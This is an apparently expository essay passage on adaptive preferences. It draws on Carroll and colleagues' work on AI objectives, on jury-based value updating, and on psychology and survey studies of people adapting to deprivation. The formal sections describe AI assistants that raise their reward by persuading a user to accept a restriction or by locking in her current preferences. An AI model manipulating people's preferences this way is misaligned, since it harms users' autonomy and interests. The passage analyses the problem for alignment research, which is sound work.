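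Suppose Meera has her first ratings and the school is shut. An assistant can campaign to open it, which takes five months and always works, or spend a month persuading her that housework isn't so bad, after which she has her second ratings. Over H months, her ratings total 4 × 5 + 9(H − 5) = 9H − 25 with the campaign and 4 + 6(H − 1) = 6H − 2 with persuasion. The campaign gives the higher total only if H is at least 8. If the campaign has a one-in-ten chance of working, and the assistant can still persuade her after it fails, H must be at least 38 for the campaign to give the higher expected total. An assistant whose developers trained it to please her within a single conversation would have no reason to campaign.

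A longer horizon does not always solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues consider a person who can change from one set of preferences to another but not back. They prove that if her long-run average score is higher after the change than the best she could get without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always influence her. This applies to Meera if nobody can open the school, because her long-run average score would be 6 after the change and at most 4 without it.

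### Whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores count. The table applies them to Meera in two situations. In one, she has adapted, the school is open, and a month there would bring back her first ratings. In the other, she has her first ratings, the school is shut, and a month of persuasion would give her her second ratings. The horizon is ten months, her ratings don't change without the assistant, and she doesn't mind the persuasion itself.

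| Objective | Ratings that count | Does the assistant encourage her to go to school? | Does it talk her into accepting the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Yes | Yes |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | No | No |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | No | No |
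| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each moment, which the assistant may not change | No | No |
| Myopic | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | No | No |
| Privileged | One set, picked by the developers | Only if they pick her first ratings | No |
| ParetoUD | All sets, each of which must like the result at least as well as inaction | No | No |

Either of the two objectives that would reliably lead the AI to take Meera to school would also lead it to talk her out of wanting to go. Carroll and colleagues give a reason to expect this by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to bother her, but she will be glad it did once she is exercising. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, but no formula that uses only the numbers can do both. A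 fuller description might distinguish the two cases, as a record of the ban would in Meera's, but someone would still have to tell the system that a ban is a bad way to acquire preferences and a term at school is a good one.

Initial reward gives the assistant no incentive to change Meera's ratings, which makes it look safe, but how well it works depends on when the assistant meets her. If they meet before the ban, the assistant keeps pressing for school however resigned she becomes. If they meet after she has spent nine years at home, the assistant treats her second ratings as fixed, so it has a reason to steer her back to housework if a friend's visit revives her interest in school. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also class reading preferences from the state of the world as a form of initial reward, but note that a state may record preferences from different times.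 For example, a school building may reflect the wishes of a council that wanted girls taught, while the padlock on it reflects those of a council that didn't.

The natural-shift objective is meant to avoid lock-in. Carroll and other colleagues had proposed it in a 2022 paper on recommender systems, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. People's preferences would change without the AI too, so each moment's outcome gets the score that the person would have given it had the AI done nothing, averaged over the ways she might have changed:

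Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no action) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

This removes the gain from persuading Meera to change her ratings, because ratings that the assistant has induced don't count. But "natural" here means only that the AI didn't cause the change, so any change that the authorities' ban would have caused counts as natural. Once the chance that she would have adapted by now is above 5/7, the objective favours housework, even if she has in fact kept her rating of 9.

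ParetoUD, which the paper itself proposes, is the most cautious of the eight objectives. It permits only actions that every possible version of Meera would rate at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. It rules out moving her from housework to school, because the adapted Meera would rate that as worse. It might permit an evening class that she could combine with housework, if the class scored 7 in both sets of ratings. Each version of her can therefore veto a change, regardless of how that version came about.

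These results describe the best policy for a perfect optimiser that knows exactly how people will change. Carroll and colleagues use their examples to prove that each objective can fail, not to estimate how often it will. Under simplifying assumptions, they also match the objectives to existing methods. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time resemble the real-time reward objective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the final reward objective, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. It can also be seen as myopic if each whole answer counts as a single step. Finding out how language models actually behave requires testing them.

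### Uncertainty and information

One reply in defense of preferences is that Russell designed the machine to be uncertain about what people want. A machine that is uncertain about what Meera wants has reason to ask her, to suggest a visit to the school, and to avoid steps it can't reverse. This helps a great deal when the machine might mistake her circumstances for her preferences, but much less once she has adapted, because the 4 is then what she really wants. Each question she answers will then make the machine more certain that it should leave her at home.

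Behaviour alone also can't remove uncertainty about what people prefer; some assumptions are needed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann on programs that try to learn people's preferences and biases together. Even a program that favours simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that people always do what they like least. Developers have to rule these out in advance, and they would also have to build in the possibility that the people the program observes are not free.

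Another reply is that the target should be what Meera would want with full information. Suppose she falsely believes that the school teaches girls nothing useful. If false beliefs account for more than two of the five points that study lost, correcting them raises study back above housework, which scores 6. Otherwise a fully informed Meera still stays at home. This reply suits Gabriel's version of the problem quite well, since he describes deprived people as mistaken about what they may hope for. Nussbaum, however, would say that a belief about entitlement is a value and not a piece of information.

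The earlier objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues counts against this reply. If oppression, rather than information, changed Meera's preferences, there may be no false belief to correct. They also point out that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so a system can't reject her second ratings for being inconsistent. Information can still help, since the malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds after an awareness programme. But the informed-preference reply works only to the extent that adaptation depends on false beliefs, and a formal model can't determine that extent.

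Meera may also have preferences about her preferences. She might give study a 4 and wish that she still cared about it. An assistant could then encourage her to study without overruling her. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions don't score changes from one reward function to another. They also cite the economist David George, who based a theory of welfare on second-order preferences, and report his condition that second-order preferences must not change in step with first-order ones. If Meera is glad she no longer wants school, her preferences at both levels have changed together, and the assistant has only her rating of 4 to go on.

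### Keeping the preferences up to date

Developers could ask people again at regular intervals. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 had built AI, given it the values of their time, and used it as widely as people now use language models. That AI would have held back much of the moral change that followed. To prevent this, she proposes a system that developers can update with little effort. They first learn a small set of basic reward functions from a large group of people, and describe each person by the weight they put on each function. A "jury" of these personal models votes on the AI's possible answers. Later, the developers recruit new people, estimate only their weights, and retire the oldest jurors.

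If the jury covers the last ω periods and the population's values move by at most δ per period, Freedman proves that the distance between the jury's values and the current population's is at most

estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2.

The last term is the loss from keeping old jurors. In a small test, she gave simulated people values resembling those of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The estimated models matched these people's rankings of pairs of answers 86 to 91% of the time.

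The bound measures how closely the jury follows the population, whichever way the population's preferences change. In the earlier example of 100 girls, a tenth of those who still support school adapt each year. If the developers recruit a new jury of girls each year to vote on reopening the school, the jury last votes in favour after six years. A jury drawn from the latest five years of recruits last votes in favour after eight. It supports reopening for two more years because it lags behind the population, and that lag is an error under the theorem.

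Updating is more useful once something else has ended the ban. Younger girls will then grow up wanting to go to school, and an updated system will soon adapt to their preferences, while a fixed one would keep advising them to stay at home. Even then, the developers fit the new jurors' weights to the old reward functions. If nobody in the original group disagreed about girls' schooling, those functions may be unable to represent a later disagreement about it. Updating also does little against lock-in because, as Carroll and colleagues observe, a person the system has kept in one state may ask to stay in it.

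### Governing how preferences change

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that developers should limit how AI systems change people's preferences instead of looking for the right preferences to satisfy. The system estimates a person's well-being, which includes objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences, and tries to improve it within five constraints. Her short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not conflict too much. She should endorse the result at the end. The system should not shift her preferences too far from a baseline. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open. The paper states the first four constraints as inequalities and the last only in words.

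For Meera, keeping options open is the most valuable of these constraints, because it gives the assistant a reason to give weight to the school place even while she rates it at 4. That reason weakens as the system becomes sure of her rating. The system can easily meet several of the other constraints if she has fully adapted, because her wants and values no longer conflict and at the end she endorses staying at home. The rule about beliefs covers only factual errors and does not oblige the system to correct any, so it would not apply to a conviction that the authorities were entitled to shut her out.

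The limit on influence could work against Meera. Let Δₜ be the distance at time t between her preferences and what they would have been under the baseline. The constraint requires each Δₜ to stay below a cap and their sum to stay within a budget B. If distance is the sum of the differences between her ratings, her second set is 5 + 0 + 2 = 7 from her first. Suppose the baseline is no intervention, B is 20, and the assistant's encouragement brings back her first ratings. By the third month the sum is 21, and the assistant has broken the rule. Any lasting change will eventually exhaust any fixed budget, however good it is for her. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but as they write it, a cap of 5 would keep Meera from ever getting her first ratings back, even over twenty years.

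They concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where existing preferences "encode structural harm", and they allow other baselines, such as what a human tutor would have done. If developers compare Meera with the woman she would have become without the ban, she is 7 away from the baseline before the assistant does anything. Leaving her at home breaks the budget in the third month, and the assistant stays within it by taking her to school. Under the same inequality that ruled out changing her preferences, the assistant now has to change them, although she is content and hasn't asked for help.

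## Experiments on whether people come to want what they can get

In the formal examples, a tenth of the girls who still wanted to go to school stopped wanting to in each year of the ban. That rate is invented, and a sceptic could ask whether this happens at all. Researchers would not close a school to find out, so psychologists have studied smaller changes, such as a forecast that a candidate will lose or a law that takes effect on a known date. Economists have studied whether people begin to hope for more when they gain options.

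### Warming to the likely winner

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. The survey began with a made-up expert forecast, whose five versions ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable each man's victory would be for them.

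Republicans rated Bush lower when the forecast was that he would lose, and rated Gore higher when the forecast was that Gore would win. Democrats also rated Gore lower as his chances fell, but the rise in their ratings of Bush as his chances improved was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). People with no party showed neither trend. The forecast had a small effect compared with party loyalty. Judging by the published test statistics, it explains about 4% of the variation in Bush's ratings that other factors don't explain, and about 6% in Gore's, while party explains around 40%.

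Researchers already knew that people tend to like the candidate they expect to win, but this could be because people expect their preferred candidate to win. Kay and colleagues gave people randomly varied forecasts and showed that expectations also affect what people want.

An election forecast also tells people how popular each candidate is, so they may favor the likely winner just because others do. A second experiment therefore used tuition fees instead of an election. In it, 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a small or very large increase or decrease in fees. Students rated a large change as more desirable the more likely it was, whether fees were going up or down. The likelihood of a small change made no difference to their ratings.

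This fits Elster's explanation, since people who don't care about something have no frustration to relieve when they can't get it. But students may also have drawn conclusions about the university's finances. They might have taken a likely large increase as a sign that the university badly needed the money, and a likely large cut as a sign that it could afford one. They could infer less from a small change. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either experiment.

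### Certain and uncertain restrictions

People sometimes want a thing more when it is restricted, which psychologists call reactance. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suggested that people accept a restriction when it is certain and resist it when it might still not take effect. They told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group also read that the lower limits would definitely come into force, and another read that the limits would come into force if officials voted for them, as they probably would.

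Students who expected a definite change liked lower limits more than students who read only the experts' opinion did, and those who expected a vote liked them less, though the second difference had p = 0.06. Frequent drivers accounted for both effects. Among them, the standardised coefficients were 0.41 for the definite change and −0.40 for the vote.

The second experiment controlled better for the possibility that people were just drawing conclusions about the policy's merits. Laurin and colleagues told 258 Americans about a ban on using phones while driving, either in the United States or in India. The arguments and the chance of the ban passing were the same for both countries, but only the American ban would affect the participants. When the ban was certain to pass, people who read about the American ban cared less about using a phone at the wheel than people who read about the Indian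 one. When it might still fail, they cared more, even if the chance of failure was small. This is better evidence than the tuition experiment that people are motivated to reconcile themselves to a restriction.

Students in the tuition experiment viewed a large fee increase more favourably as its likelihood rose to 80%, whereas Americans resisted a phone ban that was very likely but not certain. These results are hard to reconcile. Laurin and colleagues say that most earlier research on rationalisation concerned events that had happened or definitely would, but the election and tuition experiments concerned uncertain events. Perhaps people defend a freedom they use every day more readily than they object to a fee or a president, though neither paper tests this. Laurin and colleagues also accept that some restrictions, even certain ones, may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise.

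If certainty matters as much as these experiments suggest, Meera would rate study lowest when the ban looked permanent. A rumour that the council might lift it could raise her rating before anything changed at the school. An AI system that asked girls for their preferences while nobody was challenging the ban would then find the least demand for school.

### The day it takes effect

Kristin Laurin later studied how quickly people come to accept an expected change, surveying people shortly before and after it took effect (*Inaugurating Rationalization*, 2018). *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018), from the Association for Psychological Science, describes her three studies. In San Francisco, people surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect viewed it more favourably than people surveyed on the Tuesday before. Different people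 answered each time, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

In Ontario, Laurin surveyed smokers twice around a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Smokers resurveyed after the ban said that less of their past smoking had taken place there than they had first reported, while those resurveyed just before it didn't change their answers. This is a change in what people say they used to do rather than in what they want, but it could also mislead an assistant. If Meera came to remember that she had hardly attended school, an assistant that asked how much she had lost through the ban would get too low an answer.

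In the third study, which Laurin preregistered, she surveyed the same Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved once he took office, even among people who had preferred another candidate and those who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. Everyone lived through the same inauguration, so there was no comparison group, though the two earlier surveys give some idea of whether opinion was already changing. Such shifts are not always large. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, attitudes to same-sex marriage moved less after the Supreme Court legalised it than support for abortion rights did after *Roe v. Wade*.

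Laurin concludes that polls taken before a policy starts will exaggerate the opposition it will meet. By the same reasoning, polls taken afterwards are a poor test of whether the policy was a good idea, since people may come to like a bad policy too. Developers who change an AI system and then ask users whether they like the new version have the same problem.

Attachment to existing rules can also be much larger than these short-term shifts. *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA* (Hamrak and Simonovits, 2026) used survey data from 5,053 people to compare support for keeping real drugs legal with support for legalising hypothetical drugs with corresponding properties. Support for the median legal drug was 39 points higher than for its hypothetical counterpart, while support for the median illegal drug was 13 points lower. Information about harm reduced the advantage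 of legal drugs by about 18 points. Some of that advantage could come from familiarity, because people have seen friends drink alcohol but have never seen anyone take an invented drug.

### A flaw in the classic experiment

For half a century, the best-known evidence that people adjust their preferences came from a design the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate or rank a set of objects, choose between two of them, then rate or rank the whole set again. They usually place the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists interpreted this as people easing the discomfort of giving something up.

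Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, point out that people's ratings of two options can move apart after a choice even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose everyone first rates two paintings 5. Half of them would rate the first painting 6 and the second 4 if they were more careful, and the other half would do the reverse. Each person then chooses the painting they like better and rates both again. If they are more careful this time, the chosen painting goes from 5 to 6 and the rejected one from 5 to 4. Choosing appears to have changed their taste, but it only revealed the preference they already had.

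In one experiment, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half the students made this choice after the first ranking and before the second, as in Brehm's design, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose only after the second ranking, yet their prints had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 places, which the later choice can't have caused. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

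Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the theorem Chen and Risen used to support their criticism is wrong as stated. But the experiment doesn't depend on the theorem and is enough to show that the old design can't be taken at face value.

The same mistake is easy to make about girls who leave school. If girls who chose to leave later say they never cared for school, some may have adapted, but others will have left because they never cared for it. This particular problem doesn't arise with Meera, because the ban kept her out whether or not she wanted to go.

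Researchers have since corrected the design, often by subtracting the change that appears when people choose last. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) combined four corrected results and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies of 2,191 people and found an effect of 0.40. Choosing does seem to change preferences, but by less than psychologists used to think.

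The effect does not appear in every experiment. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) paid people according to their choices between lotteries. They first paired each of eight lotteries with one that was obviously better or worse, which let them determine at random whether a participant would reject or choose it. Participants then chose between each original lottery and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. The 586 people in the main analysis picked the original lottery an average of 6.05 times out of eight if they had chosen it before, and 6.02 times if they had rejected it. This suggests that merely having chosen something has little effect on preferences when people can see exactly what it is worth. The first choices were easy, however, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of hard choices that involve giving something up.

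Even if choosing an option makes people like it more, that is weak evidence about Meera, who didn't choose to stay at home. Sharot and colleagues (2010) asked people to choose between holiday destinations that supposedly flashed up for two milliseconds, although the screen showed only nonsense. Participants then gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked. When a computer picked for them, their ratings didn't change. If that holds more widely, this process shouldn't make people like an option more when someone else imposes it.

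By contrast, the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports a large replication in which students who wrote essays in favour of a tuition increase moved towards that view more than students who wrote about something neutral. Having a choice about writing the essay made no difference. Years of compulsory housework might therefore change Meera's attitude as much as housework she had chosen. But the students may have persuaded themselves with their own arguments, and housework doesn't require her to argue for anything. The experiments on forecasts and bans are closer to her situation because their participants didn't choose the outcome.

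### When options open

A 1993 Indian law reserved the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women, a rare case in which chance decided which girls would see a new option. In 2012 the economist Lori Beaman and colleagues published a study of 495 villages in West Bengal, based on 8,453 surveys of parents and of children aged 11 to 15. In villages that had never had a reserved seat, parents and children had lower aspirations for girls than for boys. Where a woman had led the council for two terms, this gap was 20% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among the children. Girls in these villages also did less housework and no longer lagged behind boys in schooling.

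The children's wishes differed more than their parents' did. Perhaps the parents had been adapting for longer, or knew more about what daughters would face when they married. Both explanations fit the survey data. But the survey comes closer to the conditions under which preferences first form than an experiment in which adults read one paragraph about speed limits.

Beaman and colleagues found no sign that young women's job prospects had improved, so they thought the leaders had mainly served as role models. The effects of role models and real opportunities can be hard to separate. *Can role model women in politics help married women reduce suicides?* cites research on Brazilian towns where women mayors appointed more women as senior managers, who in turn appointed more women below them. A woman there who starts hoping for a better job may be inspired by the mayor, or she may have noticed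 that the town is hiring women.

Television can also show people other ways to live. The systematic review *Policies and interventions to remove gender-related barriers to girls' school participation* describes a study by the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster, who followed women in five Indian states from 2001 to 2003 as cable television reached some of their villages. After cable arrived, attitudes toward women became more equal and fewer girls dropped out of school, while boys' dropout rates didn't change. Villages were not randomly chosen to get cable, so something else may have changed there at the same time.

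In rural Ethiopia, Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2014), in *The Future in Mind*, randomly chose people to invite to watch documentaries about men and women from similar communities who had succeeded in farming or business without help from the government or charities. A placebo group watched an Ethiopian entertainment programme, and a control group only answered surveys. Six months later, aspirations had risen only among those who saw the documentaries, and they were investing more in their children's education. In a follow-up after five years, Bernard and colleagues found that these households were still investing more in schooling, and also in their farms.

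The placebo makes it unlikely that the novelty of a film screening explains the result. The documentaries also gave nobody land, money or a school place, so they changed what people believed they could do. This fits the usual definition of an adaptive preference, under which the option only has to seem out of reach.

### Hope, information and sour grapes

It is less clear that any of this supports Elster's mechanism, which, as Nussbaum noted, applies only to things a person once wanted. Bernard and colleagues start from a different idea, that poor people leave some investments out when they picture their future. A farmer who had never thought of opening a shop has not talked himself out of wanting one. The documentary gives him the idea, much as Baber's student might learn that Sanskrit exists.

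Aspirations are also partly predictions. Suppose a mother has always wanted her daughter to become a teacher, but tells a researcher so only if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. If seeing a woman run the village raises her estimate from 10% to 60%, her answer will change even though her preference hasn't. Researchers could check for this by asking what she would want for her daughter if every job were open to girls. If that answer also changes, then either her preference or her knowledge of the jobs has changed.

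People's behavior is no better a guide to their preferences. In an experiment in Lusaka, Zambia, described in the same systematic review, negotiation lessons reduced the number of girls who dropped out of school. Many of those girls may have wanted to stay in school all along and just become better at persuading their parents. If so, the result supports Baber's view that deprived women often keep their preferences and lack only the means to act on them.

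The best support for Elster therefore comes from experiments that close off an option, particularly the one in which Americans cared less about their phones when a ban was certain to affect them. That experiment took a few minutes and concerned a minor freedom. It doesn't show that a girl who loses her school would still rate study at 4 twenty years later, and nobody could run an experiment to test that.

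Experiments also don't show which preference should count. Indian girls hoped for more after a woman had led their village, and San Franciscans came to accept a ban on plastic bottles. Both groups moved towards what had become available.

India's reserved seats could help separate learning from adaptation, because they rotate between villages. When a man wins a seat that is no longer reserved, girls in that village still know that a woman once did the job. If their aspirations stay high, they have probably learned something, but if their aspirations fall back, that would look more like adaptation, as with Elster's labourer, who prefers the city only while he lives there.

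## Surveys and panel studies of people living in deprivation

Surveys can reach people who have been poor for years. Most measure how satisfied people are, what they hope for, or whether they know that something is wrong, and these don't always go together. Meera might be miserable at home, hope for nothing else, and have no idea that she needs glasses. The evidence on satisfaction, hopes and awareness is very different, though writers often cite Sen as though his argument covered all three equally.

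### Awareness of illness

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey of Singur, a rural area near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, and Sen later compared the widows with the widowers. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, against 2.5% of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two answers. Widows in rural Bengal were generally worse off than widowers, so Sen doubted that the widows were healthier and thought they had got used to poor health. The survey can't show whether they had stopped noticing their aches or just didn't think them worth mentioning to a stranger.

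Later Indian surveys don't show the same low reporting of illness among women. *Emerging trends and patterns of self-reported morbidity in India* (Paul and Singh, 2017) used three national surveys from 1995 to 2014, and women reported more illness than men in all of them. Widowed, divorced and separated people reported more than married people, though they were probably also older. Women may still have understated how ill they were, but whatever kept the widows of Singur from reporting illness did not always keep poor Indian women from doing so.

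In *Health: perception versus observation* (2002), Sen made a similar comparison between places. People in Kerala live much longer than people in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, yet they report far more illness, and Americans report more still. Anyone who relied on these reports would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three. The gap between Kerala and Bihar remained in 2014, when, according to Paul and Singh's figures, 84 of every 1,000 people in Kerala reported cardiovascular disease, against 3 in Bihar. For other chronic diseases, the rates were 109 and 10. Kerala has more old people, but age can't explain most of the gap, because Kerala's overall cardiovascular rate was close to the national rate for people over 60 (94 per 1,000).

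Unlike these surveys, a 2010 survey of four Indian states also tested people's health. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compares what 1,149 people aged 45 to 85 said about their health in that survey with their test results. Survey staff took three blood pressure readings, and Onur and Velamuri counted an average above 140/90 as high.

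| State | Reported high blood pressure | Tested high | Share of those testing high who had not reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 3% | 47% | 94% |
| Karnataka | 16% | 41% | 74% |
| Punjab | 20% | 54% | 75% |
| Kerala | 33% | 33% | 57% |
| All four | 17% | 43% | 77% |

People in Kerala were eleven times as likely as people in Rajasthan to report having high blood pressure, but tests showed they were less likely to have it. This supports Sen's suspicion about Bihar better than his own figures do, because his figures compare reported illness with length of life, and a population can live long and still have a lot of illness.

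Kerala's reports of high blood pressure look accurate in aggregate, but individual reports often did not match the test results. More than half of those who tested high had not reported the condition, while 28% of those who tested normal had. Some of the second group probably had high blood pressure controlled by medicine. The whole sample shows a similar mismatch under a stricter cut-off of 160/100. At that cut-off, 17% tested high, the same share as reported the condition, but 76% of those who tested high had not reported it.

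Missing diagnosis, rather than adaptation to being ill, could account for all of the 77%. The survey asked whether a health professional had ever told respondents that they had high blood pressure, and a woman who has never seen a doctor can truthfully answer no. High blood pressure also often has no symptoms, so she may have had nothing to get used to. Onur and Velamuri add that the gap between reported and tested rates was about as large in an English study, although England is far richer and its health service is free.

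Adaptation is more plausible for lung disease, because people can feel the symptoms. About 43% of those with valid results failed a breathing test, but only 4% of the sample said that a professional had told them they had chronic lung disease. Someone who has coughed for twenty years, among neighbours who cough too, may think it a normal part of getting old and never see a doctor. Others may have seen a doctor who mistook the cough for a passing infection, or been unable to afford a specialist. The survey asked only about diagnosis, so all of these people would give the same answer. Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking people, before the test, whether they get out of breath and whether it bothers them. The lung figures also call for some caution because only about half the sample had valid breathing tests.

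Sen's argument also implies that within one place, the most deprived people should be the worst at noticing illness. The evidence for this is mixed. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, found that Indians with no education reported more sickness and worse health than the most educated, and concluded that researchers had been too dismissive of such reports. This shows that the reports point in the right direction, but they could still greatly understate the gap in illness between the two groups. For example, if 60% of uneducated people are ill and half of them notice, while 30% of educated people are ill and 90% of them notice, the uneducated will report more illness, 30% against 27%, even though half of their illness goes unreported. Some groups also seem to fit Sen's account. The Paniya tribes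 report good health despite being among the most deprived people in Kerala, and Larocque, Mohindra and colleagues (2007) asked whether those reports are misleading.

Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, tried to measure directly the standards people use to rate their health. Using a survey of 33,940 Indians aged 60 and over, they checked whether people with similar disabilities, chronic illnesses and hospital stays rated their overall health the same. Women's ratings depended on which region they lived in. Within regions, neither gender nor schooling seemed to make much difference. That fits Sen's contrast between states better than his contrast between widows and widowers. However, the method can't distinguish a group that rates every level of health one step too high from a group in slightly better health. This matters because we would expect a uniformly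 lower standard if deprived people had adapted.

### Satisfaction in poverty

Sen wrote that a deprived person who accepts hardship with "non-grumbling resignation" might not appear badly off if we measure her pleasure or her fulfilled desires. On a broad reading, this claim predicts that people who become poor will be unhappy at first and then recover, even if they stay poor.

Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016) tested this in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*. They used a German survey that interviews the same people every year and asks how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. It covered almost 54,000 people between 1985 and 2012. They counted a person as poor if her household's income, adjusted for its size, was below 60% of the national median. Their model is roughly

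Sᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βCᵢₜ + Σₖ θₖPₖᵢₜ + error,

where Sᵢₜ is person i's satisfaction in year t, αᵢ is a constant for that person, γₜ is a constant for the year, and C covers circumstances such as marriage and employment. Pₖ is 1 if she is poor and became poor k years ago. The constant αᵢ means that the model compares each person with herself before she was poor, so it doesn't matter if some people are more cheerful than others or use the scale differently. If people adapt, θₖ should start out negative and shrink towards zero as k grows.

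Across 8,115 spells of poverty, satisfaction generally did not recover while people remained poor. It was around 0.2 to 0.3 points lower in the first year and about as much lower in every later year, including among people who had been poor for five years or more. Women in that last group partly recovered, but only because of those who were at least 60 when they became poor. Clark and colleagues suspect that this is related to widowhood.

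Clark and colleagues also checked several ways the result could mislead. People might adapt to being poor while also getting poorer, so that the two effects cancel out, but allowing for the depth of poverty made no difference. Resilient people might both adapt and escape poverty early, leaving only the others in the later years, but the pattern over time looked much the same when they dropped the short spells. The result also didn't just reflect the familiar finding that people don't get used to unemployment. Fewer than a tenth of the spells began with job loss, and satisfaction recovered more in those than in most others, probably because people found work again while remaining poor.

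A fifth year on the same low income may be harder than the first, because families use up their savings and their cars and washing machines break down. If so, people could be adapting somewhat even when their reported well-being stays flat.

Even so, this is strong evidence, at least for the Germans in this survey, against the broad reading that we can ignore poor people's reports of satisfaction because poor people get used to anything. But Sen was writing about "longstanding deprivation" among people who may lack food and clothing. Clark and colleagues had to leave out everyone who was already poor when the survey first reached them, because they could not tell how long those people had been poor. A woman who has been poor all her life also has no satisfaction from before she was poor to compare with. The people they included had all been better off before, and few stayed poor for long.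 Of about 4,600 spells of poverty among women, fewer than 300 lasted five years.

The drop is also small. A person just below the poverty line loses 0.14 points, about as much as marriage adds, and someone with an income of half the line loses 0.35. The average score in the survey is close to 7, so a typical person in serious poverty might answer 6.65. Poverty lowers her score, and the effect lasts, but a system that used only scores might rate her as doing fairly well.

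### Satisfaction and disability

Panel studies of disability disagree about how far satisfaction recovers. Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in Germany and Britain from before they became disabled until several years afterwards, and found that their happiness dropped and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) found more recovery in British data, where people regained about half of the satisfaction they had lost after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one. Clark and colleagues looked at people who became disabled and poor in the same year, about 5% of their cases. Those estimates fluctuate and show no steady recovery, but they can't separate the effects of disability from those of poverty. Disability in that survey is also a legal status, which a third of the people who have it later lose at least once.

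In 1999 the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger reported that 54% of the people they interviewed with serious, lasting disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. This doesn't necessarily contradict the panel studies, because a person can rate her life as good and still rate it lower than she did before. The panels also cover only people who became disabled, not people who were born with disabilities.

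Philosophers dispute whether to discount disabled people's contentment as adaptation. The incomplete recovery in these findings weakens the case for discounting it, because people whose answers still show a loss years later can clearly still report one. It would also be inconsistent to trust their answers when they fall but dismiss them when they are high. The findings don't show how much of the drop comes from the disability itself, since many people who become disabled also lose a job or can no longer visit friends whose houses have stairs.

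### Aspirations

The clearest evidence that disadvantage lowers what people aim for comes from a British study of people born in 1970, who said at 16 what education and work they hoped for. Burchardt (2009), in *Agency Goals, Adaptation and Capability Sets*, compared their answers with disadvantages including low school achievement, poor housing, family money problems, an unemployed father and a health problem. Teenagers from disadvantaged backgrounds were less likely to aim for further education or a profession. Among those who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly affected whether they chose to.

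Ten years later, those with modest aspirations were more likely to have achieved them. Suppose one girl hopes to work in a shop and does, while another hopes to be a doctor and becomes a nurse. If we measure how well their lives are going by whether they achieved their goals, the first girl is doing better than the second. Burchardt concludes that we also have to ask what options a person had when she formed her goals. This is a problem for Sen as well as for utilitarians, because he gives weight to people's goals beyond their own well-being.

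Lower aspirations aren't necessarily adaptive preferences. A teenager who says she will work in a shop may be making an accurate prediction, or her family may need her wages now, which makes staying at school less of an option than it looks. Some people also have good reasons to value things other than a degree. Still, none of these teenagers chose their parents' income. LibreTexts endorses Burchardt's view that when choices follow past disadvantage so systematically, the pattern is itself an injustice. That conclusion holds whether the teenagers had stopped wanting to become doctors or only stopped expecting to.

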